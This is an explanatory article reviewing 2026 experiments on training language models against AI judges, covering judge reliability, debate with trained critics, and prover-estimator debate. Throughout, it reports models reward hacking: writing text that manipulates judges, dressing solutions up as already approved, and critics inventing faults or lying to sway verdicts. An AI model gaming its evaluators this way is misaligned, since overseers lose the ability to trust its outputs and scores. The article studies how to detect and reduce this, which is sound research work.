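| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 68% | 100% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 57% | 91% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60% | 88% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47% | 58% | 33% |

Average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than 4 points in any of the 12 combinations of model and judge. When Wang rewarded correct answers directly, the larger model gained 5.4 points, so the judge had been limiting its improvement. The smaller model made no clear gain even with this direct reward.

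The wrong solutions often look ordinary. In one that the 7B judge accepted, every step is correct until the last, where the model adds 5, 8 and 28 and gets 31.

Accuracy on the solutions written during training did rise early in 11 of the 12 combinations. Wang checked four of them and found that the model's random samples had mostly moved closer to the answers it was already most likely to give. An early rise in this accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the model can solve more problems.

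Better judges help, but training against a judge can fail even when that judge agrees closely with a trusted one. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained small judges to imitate a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, and then trained other models against them on open-ended requests. They treated the larger model's scores as correct. When the small judges scored without reasoning first, most of the trained models eventually got the maximum score of 9 from them, while the larger model's scores for the same answers peaked and then fell. Making the small judge bigger raised the peak and delayed the fall but never prevented it.

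When the judges were trained on the larger model's reasoning, the scores the larger model gave kept rising too. Those scores were meant to measure true performance, but Liu and colleagues read the answers and found that the trained models had stopped doing the tasks. They were writing text that manipulated whichever judge scored it, including the larger model. One of them, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, reached 89.6% on the creative-writing part of a public benchmark with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

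A 14B judge without reasoning and a 4B judge with reasoning agreed with gpt-oss-120b almost equally on existing answers, with alphas of 0.88 and 0.86, so this measure would not have predicted these different outcomes.

Zhou found that in mathematics as well, errors a model learns from one judge mislead other judges. After a small Qwen3 model trained on its own verdicts, three judges from different developers unanimously accepted 55% of its wrong answers, up from 44%. Adding judges to a panel therefore gives limited protection against such errors.

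### A generator and a critic

In August 2026, a Google DeepMind team tested whether an opponent could protect a fixed judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model learned to solve problems similar to those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard competition for school students. The team used half of the problems for training and half for validation. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, could solve about 67% of the validation problems by itself. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

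In the baseline, the only player is the generator, which writes a solution. The judge reads it and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. The reward *r* is the share of votes in favour.

In the debate version, the same model also plays a critic. The critic reads the solution and writes a reply of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and receives a penalty for longer replies. The judge reads both texts before voting. The generator's reward is *r* and the critic's is 1 − *r*, so the critic's reward is highest when it persuades the judge that the solution is wrong. Each batch trains both the generator and the critic.

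Only the generator's solution matters, so the team discards the critic after training, according to its blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. The team even lets the critic lie, as long as pressure from the critic makes the generator's first answers more accurate.

The team measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which compares its verdicts with the answer key:

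MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)],

where TP and FP count the right and wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and TN and FN count the wrong and right ones that it rejected. If *p* is the share of all solutions accepted, the same quantity is

MCC = (*a* − *b*) · √[*q*(1 − *q*) / (*p*(1 − *p*))].

It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts have no relation to the truth. In the invented run above, it falls from 0.53 to 0.44 and then to 0.18. The team defines reward hacking as a fall in this number during training.

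### What the critic changed

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy | Accuracy after the peak | Judge's MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Falls | Falls steadily |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% | Holds | Stable for much longer |
| Answer key | 77.3% | Holds | – |

Training with the answer key scored 4.7 points higher than training with the judge alone, and debate recovered 2.1 of those points, or 45%. That share is uncertain because the published intervals imply that debate's lead over the judge-alone baseline was between about 0.7 and 3.5 points. Even that range is too narrow, since it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

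The team points out that the stable accuracy matters more than the higher peak. A developer without an answer key can't pick the best moment to stop training, so a method whose accuracy holds steady is safer than one whose accuracy rises and then falls.

Slower learning may explain part of this stability. The team cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two-player training stable, and only about half of each batch trained the generator to produce solutions. The three baseline runs differed only in their random seeds, so none tested slower single-player training. However, debate accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and then held, which is some evidence that the critic did more than delay the decline.

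In the baseline, the generator learned to make its solutions look as if someone had already approved them. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions used one such device. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic present, the generator didn't develop these habits, though it still skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem flawed. The judge kept working through the solution and the critique step by step.

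Other ways of protecting the judge did worse. Asking it to pick the better of two solutions led to faster reward hacking than having it score each one separately, because the judge often chose for reasons other than correctness. Splitting solutions into short numbered steps lowered the peak.

When the baseline was trained on a fifth of the problems, its reward on those problems rose faster, but its accuracy on new problems was worse. The team suggests that learning to fool the judge transfers between problems more easily than learning mathematics does. A trick that fools the judge may work on any question, but a technique for counting arrangements doesn't help with geometry.

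### Weaker judges and an extra round

The team then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. The generator exploited this judge sooner. Accuracy and the judge's MCC held up better with a critic than in the baseline, and better still when the generator could also reply to the critique. This three-turn version nearly matched the accuracy of the two-turn version with the stronger judge. The reply didn't help with the stronger judge, which the critic was already keeping reliable.

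An extra turn is therefore a partial substitute for a good judge. It also leaves a smaller share of each batch for training the first solution, which may again have delayed the exploitation. In the transcripts, the critic often invented faults in the solution, and the generator became more accusatory in its reply. The judge still focused more on the mathematics than it did in the shorter debates.

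It is less certain why a weak judge fails sooner. The DeepMind team stresses the gap between the judge and the trained model, but weakening the judge both widens that gap and makes the judge worse in absolute terms. Wang tried to separate these causes by comparing pairs of runs. In one pair, a 3B judge was further ahead of its 0.5B model, in both size and skill, than a 7B judge was of its 1.5B model. If the gap determined how soon a judge fails, the 3B judge should have lasted at least as long. But its rate of rejecting wrong solutions halved after about 26 steps, compared with 90 for the 7B judge.

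This is evidence against the gap being the main cause, but 12 combinations are too few to be statistically conclusive. Wang also never tested a judge clearly less capable than the model it trained, which is the case that matters for supervising stronger systems.

### When the critic exploits the judge

In preliminary runs without the word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks, the judge sided with the critic on almost every problem, and the generator's accuracy collapsed. The DeepMind team attributes this to the judge's length bias. The critic also has the advantage of reading the generator's solution before it replies, so it can adapt its attack.

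Even with the limit, the critic relied partly on emphasis and demands for a particular verdict. It sometimes exposed real gaps in the reasoning and sometimes quibbled about the wording of the problem. In some runs, the critic was instructed to be an honest broker and confirm correct solutions. It followed these instructions early in training but rarely later, and ended up behaving like critics told to argue against every solution.

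The reward overrode instructions to be dishonest in the same way. When the prompt told the generator to give wrong answers and hide the error, training with or without a critic brought its peak accuracy close to that of a generator with the normal prompt. This is a mild test, because an instruction in a prompt is much easier to train away than a goal the model has already learned.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* also describes a parallel 2026 experiment in which another team trained a Qwen3-30B generator and critic on easier problems. The generator's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to raise spurious objections to correct solutions, and the judge's verdicts got worse. The DeepMind team thinks the results may have differed because the problems were easier. The Qwen3 model could already solve most of them, so the other team had to limit the model's reasoning to leave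 room for improvement.

The solutions could improve even while the judge got worse. Suppose a critic's attacks cut the acceptance of right solutions from 90% to 30% and of wrong ones from 40% to 5%. If 80% of solutions are right, the judge's accuracy falls from 84% to 43%. But a right solution is still 25 points more likely than a wrong one to be accepted, so the generator still gains by being right. The learning signal disappears when the judge is equally likely to accept right and wrong solutions. This would happen if the critic won against every solution, as it nearly did in the runs without a word limit.

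A developer who wants a better generator can therefore tolerate some exploitation by the critic. One who wants reliable verdicts can't.

### Whether the critic has to learn

Training a critic is expensive, and a fixed one might do. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested this in 2026 without changing any weights. For each problem, a model wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each, and the judge estimated the probability that each solution was right after reading each critique. The group then calculated what would happen if the generator submitted the best of *n* solutions in the judge's eyes. If the 50 solutions are ranked from worst to best, the one at rank *k* is chosen with probability

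(*k*/50)ⁿ − ((*k* − 1)/50)ⁿ.

With *n* = 1, the top solution has a 2% chance of being selected, and with *n* = 10 the chance is about 18%. Raising *n* therefore simulates stronger training. The same calculation for critiques, with the ranking reversed, simulates a better-trained critic.

On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's opinion alone raised the acceptance rate but lowered accuracy. Adding an ordinary critic reversed the loss of accuracy, and allowing a reply to the critic raised it further. Selecting the most damaging critiques made almost no difference. On visual puzzles, selection raised accuracy by about 20 points even without a critic. On formal proofs, adding a critic reduced exploitation of the judge, but allowing a reply lowered accuracy.

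These results cover only 28 problems, chosen because the model usually failed them, though 30 randomly chosen problems gave similar results. The DeepMind team came to nearly the opposite conclusion about critics that don't learn. In its preliminary runs, debate with such a critic was no better than the baseline.

Different methods may explain the disagreement. Choosing among 50 solutions can't produce a kind of solution that the model never wrote, so an untrained critic faces only familiar errors. In a long training run, the generator can learn to make errors that a fixed critic misses, but a critic that is also being trained may learn to catch them. Arcadia Alignment notes that its selection may have been too weak for a better critic to matter. A long run with a strong fixed critic, at the same learning rate as the usual debate run, would be a more direct comparison.

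### Assigned sides and divided claims

The first success in training debaters came two years earlier. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to debate questions about short stories that the judge couldn't read. Each debater was assigned an answer, right or wrong, and its reward was a fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo judge's confidence in that answer. Because the answers were assigned, training could improve only the arguments and the judge's verdicts.

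The judge's accuracy was 4 points higher with the fully trained debaters than with debaters that had only imitated example debates. The fully trained debaters also quoted 96% more words from the stories. For comparison, Arnesen and colleagues trained a consultant, which argued without an opponent. It persuaded the judge more often as training went on, but the judge became no more accurate. The consultant also quoted less and repeated itself more.

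The debaters' new skills worked on a judge they had never trained against. Their win rates with the training judge and with an unmodified GPT-4o correlated at 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the consultants. The consultants had apparently learned more of what appealed specifically to the training judge.

Rebuttal seems to have contributed little. Most of the benefit came from showing the judge evidence for both sides. When two consultants argued for opposite answers without reading each other's speeches, the judge was right 75% of the time, compared with 77% for debates. The judge was also just as accurate after one-round debates, which leave no chance to answer the opponent, as after two-round debates.

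Prover–estimator debate is a more elaborate kind of debate that tries to stop a debater from hiding an error inside an argument too complicated to check. A prover divides a claim into smaller claims, and an estimator estimates the probability that each is true. The prover picks the smaller claim on which it thinks the estimator is most mistaken, and the two repeat the process on that claim until they reach one simple enough for an outside check. In theory, a dishonest prover gains nothing if the estimator's probabilities are accurate.

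Guan and Hou (*When Debate Fails*, 2026) tried to train such a prover and estimator with Llama models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, again on questions about stories. The estimator's penalty on each claim was (*y* − *p*)², where *p* is the probability it gave that the claim was true, and *y* is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. Always answering 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.25 per claim. The 1B estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6, and in a sample debate from the 3B model, the estimator's probabilities were all near 0.5. The prover's average reward stayed near or below zero.

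Guan and Hou conclude that incentives that are good in theory may not be learnable in practice, and that the problem isn't only one of scale, but their evidence for the second conclusion is thin. The 1B prover's behaviour hardly changed during training, so it can't show what behaviour the incentives would produce. In the sample debate, even the 3B prover's smaller claims had little logical connection to the claims they were meant to support, as one would expect from such a small model. The experiment shows that this method needs more capable debaters, but it gives little evidence of how those debaters would behave.

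### When an opponent corrects the judge

A critic improves the training signal if it lowers the judge's acceptance rate for wrong solutions more than for right ones. To do this, it needs objections that are true of wrong solutions but not of right ones. In one debate from the DeepMind experiment, the generator's answer assumed a minimum value, the critic pointed out that no permitted numbers could produce that value, and the judge correctly rejected the answer. Bold type and confident accusations work equally well against any solution, so they lower both acceptance rates together.

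Elasky and colleagues found that in the three pairings where a critic helped the judge, the critic cut the judge's acceptance of wrong solutions by 7 to 10 points. They argue that accepting a wrong solution does more harm in training than rejecting a correct one, because the first teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while the second only withholds a reward.

The judge must also be able to check the critic's claims, and a correct verdict doesn't prove that it checked them. Arcadia Alignment gives an example in which a critic attacks a formula for the average length of a random walk. The walk starts at the middle of three points in a row and ends once it has reached both outer points. The formula gives 6 steps. The critic says the average is 4, and the judge then gives the solution no chance of being right. The true average is 5, because the walk takes one step to reach an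 outer point and an average of four more to reach the other. The critic was right that the formula fails but wrong about why, and a judge that accepts such a calculation would probably also accept one against a correct formula.

A correct critic may also fail to persuade the judge. The DeepMind team trained critics with the answer key and kept the solutions fixed. The critics readily learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but they were slow to learn how to persuade the judge of the correct verdict.

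A judge can accept fewer wrong answers by solving the problem before it reads the proposed solution. Zhou's judge still accepted 72% of wrong answers when told to recompute them, but only 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer first. This worked because the judge could solve those school problems. A judge that solves two problems in three and accepts only answers that match its own would reject about a third of the right ones, so it would be poorly suited to training a more capable model.

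Of the judge's biases, a preference for a style is the one an opponent is least likely to correct. If both sides use the style, its effect may cancel out in a single debate, but not in training, where each update compares several attempts by the same player. If the judge likes confident wording, the more confident of two equally good solutions gets a higher reward, even if the critic is just as confident both times. The critic can remove this advantage only by persuading the judge to disregard the wording.

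That limit matters for moral and political arguments, where the judge has no final answer to check and style may count for more. None of these teams trained debaters on such questions. The DeepMind team suggests using a stronger model in place of the answer key on such tasks. But the models that Liu and colleagues trained against a small judge also fooled two stronger ones, so rising scores from a stronger judge would not prove that the arguments had improved.
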